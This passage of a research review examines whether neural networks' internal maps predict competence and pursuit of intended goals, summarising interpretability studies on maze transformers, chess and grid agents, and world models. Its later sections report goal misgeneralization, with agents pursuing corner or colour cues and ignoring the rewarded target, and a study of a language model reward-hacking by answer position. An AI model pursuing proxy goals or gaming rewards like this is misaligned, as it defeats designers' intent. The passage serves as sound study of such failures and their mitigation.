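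In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied something closer to connections in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They found that the network represents the best moves later in the game, and that in some positions its choice depends heavily on this information. Finding these future moves shows more than finding the current board would, because the network receives the current board as input. To represent a future move, the network needs some information about where the game will go after the present one. But the best continuation is only one path through the state graph, and the network may not represent any of the branches beside it, including losing ones.

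### Mazes written out as lists of connections

In maze experiments, researchers can state the connections explicitly. A transformer receives a list of linked pairs of cells in random order, such as "(1,2) is linked to (1,3)", followed by a start and a target. It must output the shortest path between them. Each maze is new, so the network cannot store the layout in its weights and has to assemble it from the list.

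Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, used linear probes to reconstruct the walls of a whole maze from the activity at a single token, the one that marks the start of the answer. They also found that the networks represented positions and connections in different places. Nearby cells tended to have similar encoding vectors. These vectors are the same for every maze, so they can reflect distance on the grid but not where a particular maze has walls. Later in the network, an attention head, which gathers information from earlier tokens, drew mostly on cells directly connected to the current one.

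Yet the networks sometimes produced paths that went through walls. On branching mazes, the better of the two main models reached the target 99.2% of the time, but only 84.0% of its paths were valid, so in about 15% of mazes it must have crossed a wall to get there. Checking only where each path ended would have missed these errors.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) traced how a maze-solving transformer collects the connections between cells, and then edited those connections one at a time. They studied two six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The two differ mainly in how they encode a token's place in the input. The training mazes had no loops, so only one route connected any two cells.

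Each connection in the list takes up four tokens: a cell, a link sign, another cell and a semicolon. In the first layer, some attention heads attend from each semicolon to the cells one and three tokens earlier. They copy information about both cells to the semicolon, which then holds the connection. Three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's do this. If the maze's cells are coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's three heads copies mostly from black cells and the other two mostly from white ones. Every connection joins a black cell to a white one, so together the three heads can copy information about both.

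### What a sparse autoencoder finds

To isolate single connections, Spies and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites another network's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the standard form, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

where $h$ is the original activity, $f$ lists the strength of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while penalizing $f$ for having many active features. There are more features than dimensions in $h$, so the method can separate features that the network stores in superposition. Here the autoencoder turned 512 numbers into 2,048 features, of which about 21 were active at a time for Terry and 28 for Stan.

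A probe tests for a property the researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so it can reveal structure nobody expected. Someone still has to interpret its features. Cao and colleagues found that their Othello detector improved from 68% to about 75% when they measured steps in the features of one type of sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activity. Other types helped less or not at all.

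Spies and colleagues used decision trees to find which features indicated each connection in two maze models, Terry and Stan. Terry had one feature per connection. Stan used two, a general feature for semicolons and another for the specific connection. They think this split may explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks with linear probes failed, since a probe's direction would mix the two features.

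The attention heads provided independent support. In Stan, the information they wrote to the semicolons closely matched the autoencoder's features after the researchers accounted for the general feature. Replacing a head's output with its average over mazes without a particular connection also weakened the feature for that connection.

### Switching connections on and off

Spies and colleagues then changed single features and checked whether the network's path fitted the altered maze. They set a connection's feature to a high value to add the connection, or to zero to remove it. In one example, switching on the link between cells (1,2) and (1,3) made Terry follow a route that did not exist in the input maze. This is more direct evidence about topology than editing the taxi's position, because they changed a connection and left the start and target alone.

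Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. But the comparison is uneven. A missing connection isn't in the input and has no semicolon of its own, so the researchers switched its feature on at every semicolon. An existing connection's feature is almost always active at only one semicolon, so removing it changes the activity in one place. The cells' tokens may also preserve some information about the connection after its feature is removed.

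Every attempt to remove a connection from Stan failed, because the test mazes contained more connections than its training mazes and Stan could not solve them even before the edit. The evidence that connections are harder to remove than to add therefore comes mainly from Terry.

If the asymmetry holds in other networks, false connections in an internal map may be harder to correct than missing ones. For example, correcting the false arrow out of the corridor's pit would mean removing a connection, which was the less reliable edit in these experiments.

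Stan learns a separate code for each place in the input, and it failed when the text listed more connections than any maze in its training data. But when researchers added the extra connection by editing the internal feature that represents it, Stan took the appropriate path in 35% of cases. Much of the difficulty therefore came from processing the longer text, and the later layers could sometimes plan with a map larger than any in training.

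### A map copied from the input

These experiments show that a transformer can represent individual connections and use them to choose a path, but not that it can discover connections, because the input lists every one. The first layer copies the two ends of each connection to one place, and later layers use the result. In training, the network learned to organize and follow a map it is given. High map fidelity in this setting therefore measures how accurately the network transcribes its input, not how well it could infer a missing connection from experience.

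Othello-GPT and the taxi model had a harder task, since they received only sequences of moves and had to infer the structure behind them. Spies and colleagues' experiments control connections much more cleanly, but their models did not have to find those connections. Their mazes also contain only two-way links, so in the corridor, the link sign could describe the ring but not the one-way drop into the pit.

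## Whether a more faithful map predicts competence in unfamiliar conditions

Spies and colleagues changed a maze model's route by editing its internal map, so a map can affect how well a network performs. Whether a more faithful map also predicts competence in unfamiliar conditions is a separate question, and people often conflate three versions of it. Fidelity might predict which of several agents will perform best, which tasks a given agent will fail, or when in an episode an agent is about to fail.

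Any of these predictions can hold without the others. Suppose several agents in the ring-shaped corridor have perfect maps but lose track of their cell after about 30 steps. A drop in localization accuracy would predict failure, but map fidelity would not, because it would be the same for every agent. Now suppose that agents with 12 of the 13 arrows in their maps handle a shut door better than agents with 9. The number of arrows would predict which agents do better, but it couldn't predict when one of them will fail, because it stays fixed during an episode.

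### Which tasks a language-model agent fails

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) compared an agent's moves with a map decoded from its internal activity. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal in square grids 7 to 15 cells wide, which ranged from open rooms to mazes without loops. At every step, the prompt contained the whole grid as text, and the model reasoned briefly before moving up, down, left or right. It made ten trips on each of 300 grids.

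GPT-OSS-20B did worse on larger and more cluttered grids. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model's training data are not public, so it is unclear how unfamiliar these grids were.

The researchers decoded the map by training probes on the model's activity at the last three tokens before it began to reason. Each probe predicted a cell's contents from this activity and the cell's coordinates. A two-layer network was right for about 70% of cells and did best on 11-by-11 grids, at 75.7%, where a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The two-layer probe usually found the agent and the goal, but it also gave those labels to several neighbouring cells and missed many walls. When the researchers limited it to one cell each for the agent and the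 goal, its predictions were on average less than two steps from the true positions, even on the largest grids.

This map is weakest on topology because the walls determine which cells are connected. It shows roughly where the goal lies, as a goal compass would. As in the maze models, the input already contained the layout, so the probe measures how much of the input the model retains in this part of its activity.

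The researchers then calculated the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves:

| Obstacle density | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open room) | 100.0% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
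| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures result from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the goal is directly to the right of the agent, and the model wrongly steps up. That step counts as correct on the decoded map if the map places the goal one row too high, but not if it places the goal one row too low. A map with random errors of the same size would also match many wrong moves, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how many. The match is also poorest in mazes, where finding the goal depends most on knowing which cells connect.

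The real grid predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does. Averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were right on the real grid and 82.5% on the map. When a move was wrong on the map, it was right on the real grid 86.6% of the time on the smallest grids and 61.1% of the time on the largest. The model must therefore use information about the grid that the probe doesn't recover. Allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal improved the match, but more candidates also make more moves count as right.

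A useless key also caused some wrong moves. When the researchers put one in the grid, the model picked it up on 17% of trips, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

These results don't establish that map fidelity predicts which grids the model will fail on. The decoded map was most accurate on 11-by-11 grids, where the model moved less well than on smaller ones. The probe's accuracy in locating the agent and the goal fell steadily with grid size, but larger grids are also harder for other reasons. A better test would compare grids of the same size and density to see whether the model does better on those it represents more accurately.

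### Edits that failed and a map that faded

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by activation patching. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both, and copied activity from one grid's run into the other's. The model's move never changed in 456 attempts at a single layer, including those at the tokens from which the probes had decoded the map.

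Replacing the activity in all layers at once changed the move only when done at the tokens that spell out the grid or at the token just before the answer. The first edit is close to giving the model a different grid, and the second is close to copying the other answer, so neither shows that the model uses the map that the probes decode. The researchers suggest that the information is spread across layers, which would explain why the single-layer edits failed.

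After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of probes at these tokens also fell from 75% to 60% for the map, but rose from 41.5% to 66.5% for the model's next move. A drop in measured fidelity may therefore be a normal part of choosing a move, so comparisons between agents or tasks should measure it at the same point.

In these tests, the agent never had to build a map from experience. When the researchers hid cells until the agent came near them, GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. The researchers left this harder setting to future work.

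### Prediction error and failed plans

Several other studies from 2026 examine explicit predictive models, which are separate networks trained to predict the result of an action so that a planner can compare possible actions. The evidence from these studies is indirect because the models are not maps that formed inside a policy. But the models' fidelity is easier to measure, and the planner has to use them.

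*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) tested whether prediction error distinguishes successful plans from failed ones in Push-T, a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. It ran 256 trials in each of four increasingly unfamiliar settings, from expert demonstrations in the training data to random movements with altered colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds.

Prediction error rose as the settings became less familiar. Within each setting, however, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both predictive models examined. High error could therefore indicate that a setting was unusual, but it was a poor guide to which attempts would fail there. Small visual changes sharply reduced success rates. One model, LeWorldModel, succeeded in 50.8% of trials with no visual change, 12.0% with a new agent colour and 6.0% with a new background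 colour.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, found a clearer link between fidelity and the tasks a model fails. They sorted Push-T trials by how often the block's starting position appeared in the training data. From rare positions, the same model predicted the block's movement less accurately and succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 100% from common positions.

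Sparse data could cause both the poor predictions and the planning failures, without the first causing the second. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by drawing 43.6% of training examples from rare positions instead of 27.1%. Neither planning nor predictions of the block's position changed detectably at those positions, so the cause remains unclear.

### When an episode is about to go wrong

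The best evidence on timing comes from *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (Song and Cai, 2026). The study gave language-model agents three kinds of simulated task: moving objects between rooms and containers, navigating rooms with keys and locked doors, and running software tools in a valid order. Each agent kept a written record of the state of the world. At each step, it called the language model once to choose an action based on this record, and again to update the record after the action. The simulator tracked the true state, so the researchers could score the record at every step.

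The table shows the accuracy of the record in failed runs, as a range over the three tasks and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini:

| Time | Accuracy of the written record |
|---|---|
| Three steps before the first invalid action | 79–88% |
| Two steps before | 63–73% |
| One step before | 49–58% |
| At the first invalid action | 37–46% |

Song and Cai count the record as failed once its average accuracy over recent steps drops below half. In 71% to 78% of the failed runs, the record failed before the first invalid action, typically by two steps. The invalid action came first in at most 3% of runs.

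The written record mainly describes the current state and is not an internal map, so the result is closer to localization than to knowledge of connections. It resembles the finding that the taxi model's position signal is weak before many of its illegal turns. In Song and Cai's agents, the link is partly built in because the component that chooses actions reads the record.

The figures also cover only failed runs near the difficulty level at which success collapses. To judge whether a falling score is a useful warning, we would need to know how often it falls in successful runs. If the record deteriorates in every long run, a decline will precede any late event, whether or not it causes the event.

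Success rates dropped abruptly as the tasks grew. When moving objects, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded at the smallest size, with 5 items and places to track, and never at 20 or more. The estimated size at which success dropped was about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o, 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 for Llama 3 70B. Song and Cai write that stronger models reach this point at larger sizes, but the estimate for GPT-4o mini was higher than for the larger GPT-4o.

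### Which of several models will hold up

The taxi models with the best street maps coped best with detours, but Vafa and colleagues had trained them on quite different routes from the models with poor maps. Cheung and He kept more factors constant by comparing successive versions of one predictive model during training.

They measured the model's error in physical units. They first trained a decoder to read the true physical state from the model's encodings of real images, and then froze it. Applying the decoder to the model's prediction of the next encoding gives an error $E_{\text{pred}}$, and applying it to the encoding of the real next image gives $E_{\text{repr}}$. The difference,

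$$E_{\text{excess}} = E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}},$$

isolates the part of the error that prediction adds. The table shows $E_{\text{pred}}$ and planning success on Push-T, averaged over three training runs:

| Extra passes through the training data | Change in one-step error | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% |
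| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% |

The first pass improved both prediction and planning, but later passes improved only prediction. Across the 15 versions saved from the first pass onwards, the correlation between prediction error and planning success was −0.010. Planning still had room to improve, since its success rate from rare starting positions stayed between 86% and 89%.

However, this is weak evidence that the later gains in accuracy were worthless. Each version made 150 planning attempts, so chance alone could shift its success rate by about two percentage points, which is more than the differences between the averages. The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely, but a small one could easily produce a correlation near zero.

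The result was more striking in TwoRoom, where the agent must pass through a doorway between two rooms. Extra training cut the one-step error by 93%, but planning success changed by −0.7 percentage points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). Cheung and He don't identify the cause. Perhaps most of the error came from movement across open floor, while success depended on the few predictions near the wall and doorway. Average error would then obscure how well the model predicts the connections that matter, as it does for the corridor's pit.

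*How to Train Your World Model* (Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of turning language models into predictive models for text-based tasks. The tasks included household chores, web shopping, text adventures, negotiation and a word game about deception. The agent proposed five actions, the predictive model described what would follow each one, and the agent chose the most promising. Another language model scored the accuracy of the descriptions from 1 to 10. The researchers measured the predictive model's usefulness by the agent's reward, relative to what the agent would earn with a perfect simulator.

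Ashok and colleagues tested four methods: plain prompting, prompting with random examples, retrieval of similar past experiences, and fine-tuning on past experiences. They emphasize that the methods can rank differently on fidelity and usefulness. In the text adventures, for example, Mistral 7B had a fidelity of 3.45 and a usefulness of 0.63 with plain prompting, compared with 4.20 and 0.55 with retrieval.

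But in their table, the method with the highest fidelity was also the most useful in 13 of the 20 combinations of task and language model, compared with about five expected by chance. All the exceptions were in the text adventures and the negotiations. Fidelity was therefore of some use for choosing between methods, depending on the task. An inaccurate predictive model could also be worse than none. On web shopping, the largest language model scored 0.90 without a predictive model and 0.60 with plain prompting as its predictor.

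### Comparisons across reinforcement-learning agents

Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to measuring topology in many trained agents. They trained networks to reach a goal in a small maze seen from above, and obtained 150 different representations by varying the network design and adding different prediction tasks. One of their measures was "dynamics awareness":

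$$\frac{d_{\text{random}} - d_{\text{next}}}{d_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{next}}$ is the average distance between the patterns for a state and the next state, and $d_{\text{random}}$ is the same average for a state and a randomly chosen one. If these distances are 2 and 10, the score is 0.8. A high score means that states one move apart have similar patterns, even if a wall separates other states that are the same distance apart on the grid.

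The researchers froze each representation and trained a new agent on top of it to reach 173 other goals. The representations that helped most had medium-high dynamics awareness scores, never extreme ones. Higher scores were not always better, possibly because a network may struggle to tell neighbouring states apart if their patterns become too similar. The choice of activation function, which determines how strongly each unit responds, affected transfer more than any of the added prediction tasks did.

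This test measures how quickly an agent learns something new, not how it behaves when conditions change without warning. The maze also stayed the same, so the agents never had to cope with a changed connection. Dynamics awareness is a distance measure, so it can't distinguish a one-way move from a two-way one.

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, did a similar comparison for localization. They trained several kinds of recurrent network in environments where the agent cannot see the full state, then measured how much information each network's memory held about the belief, the probability of each possible current state given everything the agent has observed. Networks whose memory held more of this information tended to earn more reward. During training, the networks also lost information about features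 that didn't affect the best action. The comparison covers only performance on the training task, so it doesn't show which networks would cope with new conditions.

### Varied training data as a confound

Even a strong correlation between map fidelity and competence could arise because varied training data improves both. Suppose one corridor agent always starts in cell 1 with every door open, while another starts anywhere and often meets shut doors. The second agent will probably learn a better map because it sees more connections. It will also practise turning round. If it copes better with a new obstacle, the cause could be its map or the practice.

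The taxi models trained on random walks had more faithful maps and coped better with unfamiliar conditions. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) reports a similar benefit for maps, with signs of a spatial map in the memory of networks trained only to predict transitions across varied mazes. Ashok and colleagues found that agents earned more reward when their predictive models had learned from a mixture of purposeful and exploratory actions than from either kind alone.

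Cheung and He added an objective that trained the model to report the physical state, and the one-step error in TwoRoom fell by 91.8%. But the same amount of extra training without the new objective cut the error by 93.1%. Without this control, the improvement would have seemed to come from the new objective.

One way to remove the confound is to give many agents the same training data, compare those with equal scores on the training task, and test whether the ones with better maps cope better with a change. The training data needs to be the same because two agents can score equally after very different experiences. A more direct way is to edit a single agent's map and leave everything else unchanged. The repairs to the taxi model's position signal and the edits to connections in maze models come closest to this, and the failed edits to GPT-OSS-20B show that it isn't always easy.

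No published study appears to have made the first comparison across many reinforcement-learning agents while measuring the connections in their internal maps. The closest is Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues' *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2021). They used one set of images to train 240 networks to encode scenes of a robot finger and a cube. They then froze these encoders and trained 11,520 policies on top of them to reach or push the cube. Almost all the reaching policies had near-perfect training scores, so differences in training data or basic ability can't explain much of the variation in how they performed in unfamiliar conditions.

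The researchers tested the policies without further training on new colours, a new shape and a real robot. They also measured how accurately a small network could read the cube's position and rotation from each encoder's output. The results for reaching depended on where they took this measurement:

| Test condition | Accuracy measured in familiar conditions | Accuracy measured under a similar shift |
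|---|---|---|
| Colours new to the policy but familiar to the encoder | Predicted reward | Predicted reward |
| Colours new to both | Did not reliably predict reward | Predicted reward well |

Fidelity in familiar conditions was therefore a poor predictor of competence when the encoder's own inputs were new. Fidelity measured under the new conditions predicted competence well and also helped to predict which policies would work on the real robot. Measuring it requires only a few labelled examples of the new conditions and takes far less computation than training a policy for each encoder.

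Träuble and colleagues also show how to adjust for a confounder. Encoders that kept different features of the scene in separate dimensions seemed to produce slightly more robust policies. To check whether this was just because those encoders were more informative, the researchers predicted each policy's success from the success obtained with five encoders of similar readout accuracy:

$$r_i = y_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \in N(i)} y_j$$

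Here $y_i$ is the success obtained with encoder $i$, $N(i)$ is the set of five similar encoders, and $r_i$ is the part of that success that readout accuracy does not explain. The apparent advantage disappeared after this adjustment. Researchers could adjust for training performance in the same way when they test whether internal maps predict competence.

This study measured an object's position and rotation, which the encoders learned before any policy existed. It doesn't show that agents with a more accurate record of connections cope better when a connection changes. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't show this either, because it establishes that competent agents have an accurate model but doesn't guarantee that an agent with an accurate model will be competent.

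## Whether a faithful map predicts pursuit of the intended goal

Even a perfect map cannot guarantee that an agent pursues the intended goal, because the state graph is the same whatever the designers want. The corridor agent could map every connection correctly and still go to cell 3 instead of fetching the coin. But agents with better maps might pursue the intended goal more often, perhaps because the same training improves both.

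### Capable agents that go to the wrong place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of such failures in trained networks, in work they released as a preprint in 2021. Their agents played simple video games whose levels a program generates at random, so memorizing a few layouts would not have helped. In each game, some cue went along with the reward throughout training, and the researchers broke the link in the test levels:

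| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| CoinRun, a game of running and jumping | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with a line | Goal is a yellow line, placed at random | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
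| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the last game, agents earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Half of the keys in the test levels were useless.

The agents found their way through mazes they had never seen, so they were still competent. But Langosco and colleagues didn't examine the agents' internal maps. The maze agents saw the whole maze from above at every step, so their success shows that they could use its connections but not whether they had stored them.

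Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, because the reward only scores behaviour in training, where several goals may earn the same score. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and a partner that knew the order was often present in training. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always went in a wrong order, the agent kept following the new partner, even though its inputs included past rewards that showed it was losing points.

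Language models can learn false cues too. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, and the model learned to choose answers by their position.

### How much variation breaks the false cue

Misgeneralization became less common when Langosco and colleagues varied the goal's position in training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it, and more randomization helped further. In the maze, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right corner and widened the region from 1 to 16 cells. The agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they still used the corner as a cue until the region was quite large. When Shah and colleagues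 repeated the CoinRun experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few training mazes with the cheese outside the corner may not be enough to teach an agent to seek the cheese. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and reaching it earns a reward of 1. An agent that always goes to the corner then gets an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible, it can produce this agent.

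Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent against an adversary that chooses the levels. The adversary picks the mix of levels that maximizes the agent's average regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible reward, and training looks for the policy that minimizes this worst case. Against the corner-seeking agent, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where the regret is close to 1. They prove that if the agent sees the whole level, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels.

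The tests used three small grid games. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first game and on a dish in the second. The third was a version of keys and chests. In the corner and key games, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the intended goal from the wrong one. In the dish game, about 1% was enough.

The researchers compared two kinds of adversary. One replays the levels with the highest estimated regret, and the other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to those levels. In the corner game, agents trained with either adversary pursued the intended goal when only 1% of levels separated the goals. When ACCEL was given the best possible reward for each level, it was robust in all three games at every positive share of such levels tested, down to 0.001%. But when it had to estimate the best possible reward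 from the highest reward so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game. The estimates were unreliable because high rewards were rare in the levels that mattered.

The researchers solved every level with a graph algorithm to calculate the best possible reward. Here an accurate map did help correct the goal, but it was part of the training process rather than the agent, and it worked only with a correct reward. The method also needs levels that separate the goals, so if the original mix has none, the adversary must be able to create them.

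### Predicting the goal from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) predicted agents' goals without using information about the agents' maps. They trained 298 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

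The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For the 108 agents that had trained without distracting objects, Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as $1/(1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)})$. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a 73% chance of choosing A. On pairs left out of the fitting, the model correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73% of the time. Training had not rewarded consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects.

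Agents usually followed shape more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. Brown and Young's model of this process gives each object a value that depends on its resemblance to the training goal. In the simplest case, after training on object $g$, the value of object $x$ is

$$v(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi_x^\top K\phi_g}{\phi_g^\top K\phi_g}$$

where $\phi$ lists an object's features, $K$ describes how strongly training on one feature affects another, and $1/\tau$ is the value of the training goal itself. Suppose shape has a weight of 3, colour has a weight of 1, and they don't affect each other. After training on a red cross, a blue cross would have three quarters of its value and a red ring one quarter.

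The model has 57 fitted parameters, which all the agents share. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. All the agents trained on the same kind of maze, so differences in maze variety can't explain their different goals. However, the study used one network design and trained each agent from a single random seed. The preference for shape may also be specific to this setup, since Langosco and colleagues' agents followed colour.

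### Goals inside navigation networks

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the goal inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a 5-by-5 region in the corner. They chose about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner forked. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances in the maze, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, so its goal depended partly on the situation. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so the network's goal depended on more than how the maze was connected.

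Each of the network's channels is a grid of activity that roughly matches the maze's layout. At one layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often drew the network to the matching part of the maze. This didn't work for every part of the maze, and moving the real cheese worked better.

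These edits changed the destination while the network continued to find its way between the walls, much as Beckmann and colleagues redirected the taxi model through its goal compass. This suggests that the network represents the destination and the layout at least partly separately. But the cheese channels record where the cheese is, so the edits may have changed the network's information about the maze rather than what it pursues. Mini and colleagues also subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese, and the network often acted as if the cheese were not there.

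The corner goal was harder to isolate. Adding a "top-right vector" to the network's activity made it more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting the vector did not make it less likely to. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found two different wrong goals in the same agent. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was present. This suggested that the agent would stop at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

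More recent studies have edited goals or plans in other networks:

- *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes that read the planned box movements of an agent playing Sokoban, and edits that steer it. These concern the route more than the goal.
- In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), researchers copied the activity of particular attention heads between prompts to steer a language model towards a chosen sub-goal.
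- *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) examines agents that are drawn to states whose internal patterns resemble the goal's. They went to the nearest such region even when a shorter path led straight to the goal. When the researchers gave all the states in one room the opposite of the goal's pattern, the agent found a way round that room.

In the last case, the patterns that represent places also determine which places attract the agent, so an error in the representation can lead the agent to the wrong destination.

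*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether researchers can read goals from a network's internals. In its experiment, a classifier given the weights of up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, could not learn to tell which task a network had learned. The paper argues that networks can realize the same goal in too many ways. This is a good reason to doubt that a general goal detector is possible, but it has little bearing on Mini and colleagues' results, which came from editing one network's activity and observing its behaviour.

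### Wrong goals or errors about the world

Some apparent cases of goal misgeneralization may come from mistakes about the environment. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether those targets are reachable. It argues that correcting false estimates reduces incompetence and goal misgeneralization, because the agent is less likely to favour a bad target.

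Behaviour alone often can't settle which kind of error occurred. Lu and colleagues' proof that some false model would excuse any failing agent also gives a minimum size for the model's error. Suppose that on goals of up to $n$ steps, an agent succeeds less than $1-\gamma$ times as often as the best possible agent, when the standard is $1-\delta$ times. At least one transition probability in the false model must then be wrong by more than

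$$\frac{(\gamma-\delta)\,p^*}{(2-\delta)\,n}$$

where $p^*$ is the best possible success rate. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$, $p^* = 1$ and $n = 10$, this is about 0.021. If researchers could show that an agent's own model was more accurate than this everywhere, a mistaken model of the transitions could not explain its failure. Nobody has done this for the agents in the misgeneralization experiments, but some of the results still favour one explanation.

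The key-collecting agents made at least one error about the world. The top right corner of the screen showed the keys an agent was already carrying, and Langosco and colleagues saw some agents spend the rest of the game trying to collect them from there. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It became good at chopping and cut down nearly all of them. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as chopping as fast as possible, but it had little experience of scarcity, so it may not have learned how regrowth works.

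The cheese network's failure is harder to explain as an error about the world. Its channels tracked the cheese in different parts of the maze, so it had information about where the cheese was, but it still went elsewhere when the cheese was far from the corner.

The other version of the opposing argument is that training varied enough to make an agent learn a full map will also stop the false cue from predicting the goal. The experiments support this only when the cue is a place. Langosco and colleagues' agents trained on randomly generated mazes and still learned to go to the corner, so varying the walls wasn't enough. Moving the cheese around helped, and it also makes an agent find routes to more of the maze. A better map and pursuit of the intended goal could therefore appear together without either causing the other.

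Varying the destination did not lead agents to pursue the intended goal when the cue was a colour. The yellow line could be anywhere in the training mazes, so the agents had to learn to reach every part of them, but training gave them no reason to prefer shape to colour. When later given the choice, they went to the yellow gem instead of the red line.

A later CoinRun experiment also suggests that information about the goal was missing. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI, to generate two hypotheses about what earned the reward. A person chose the right one, and the agent then trained briefly on the new levels with that hypothesis as its reward. It collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent. An agent that pursued both hypotheses, without the person's choice, reached 65.4%. The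 extra practice on the new levels may account for some of the gain over the ordinary agent.

### Whether a better map makes a wrong goal more harmful

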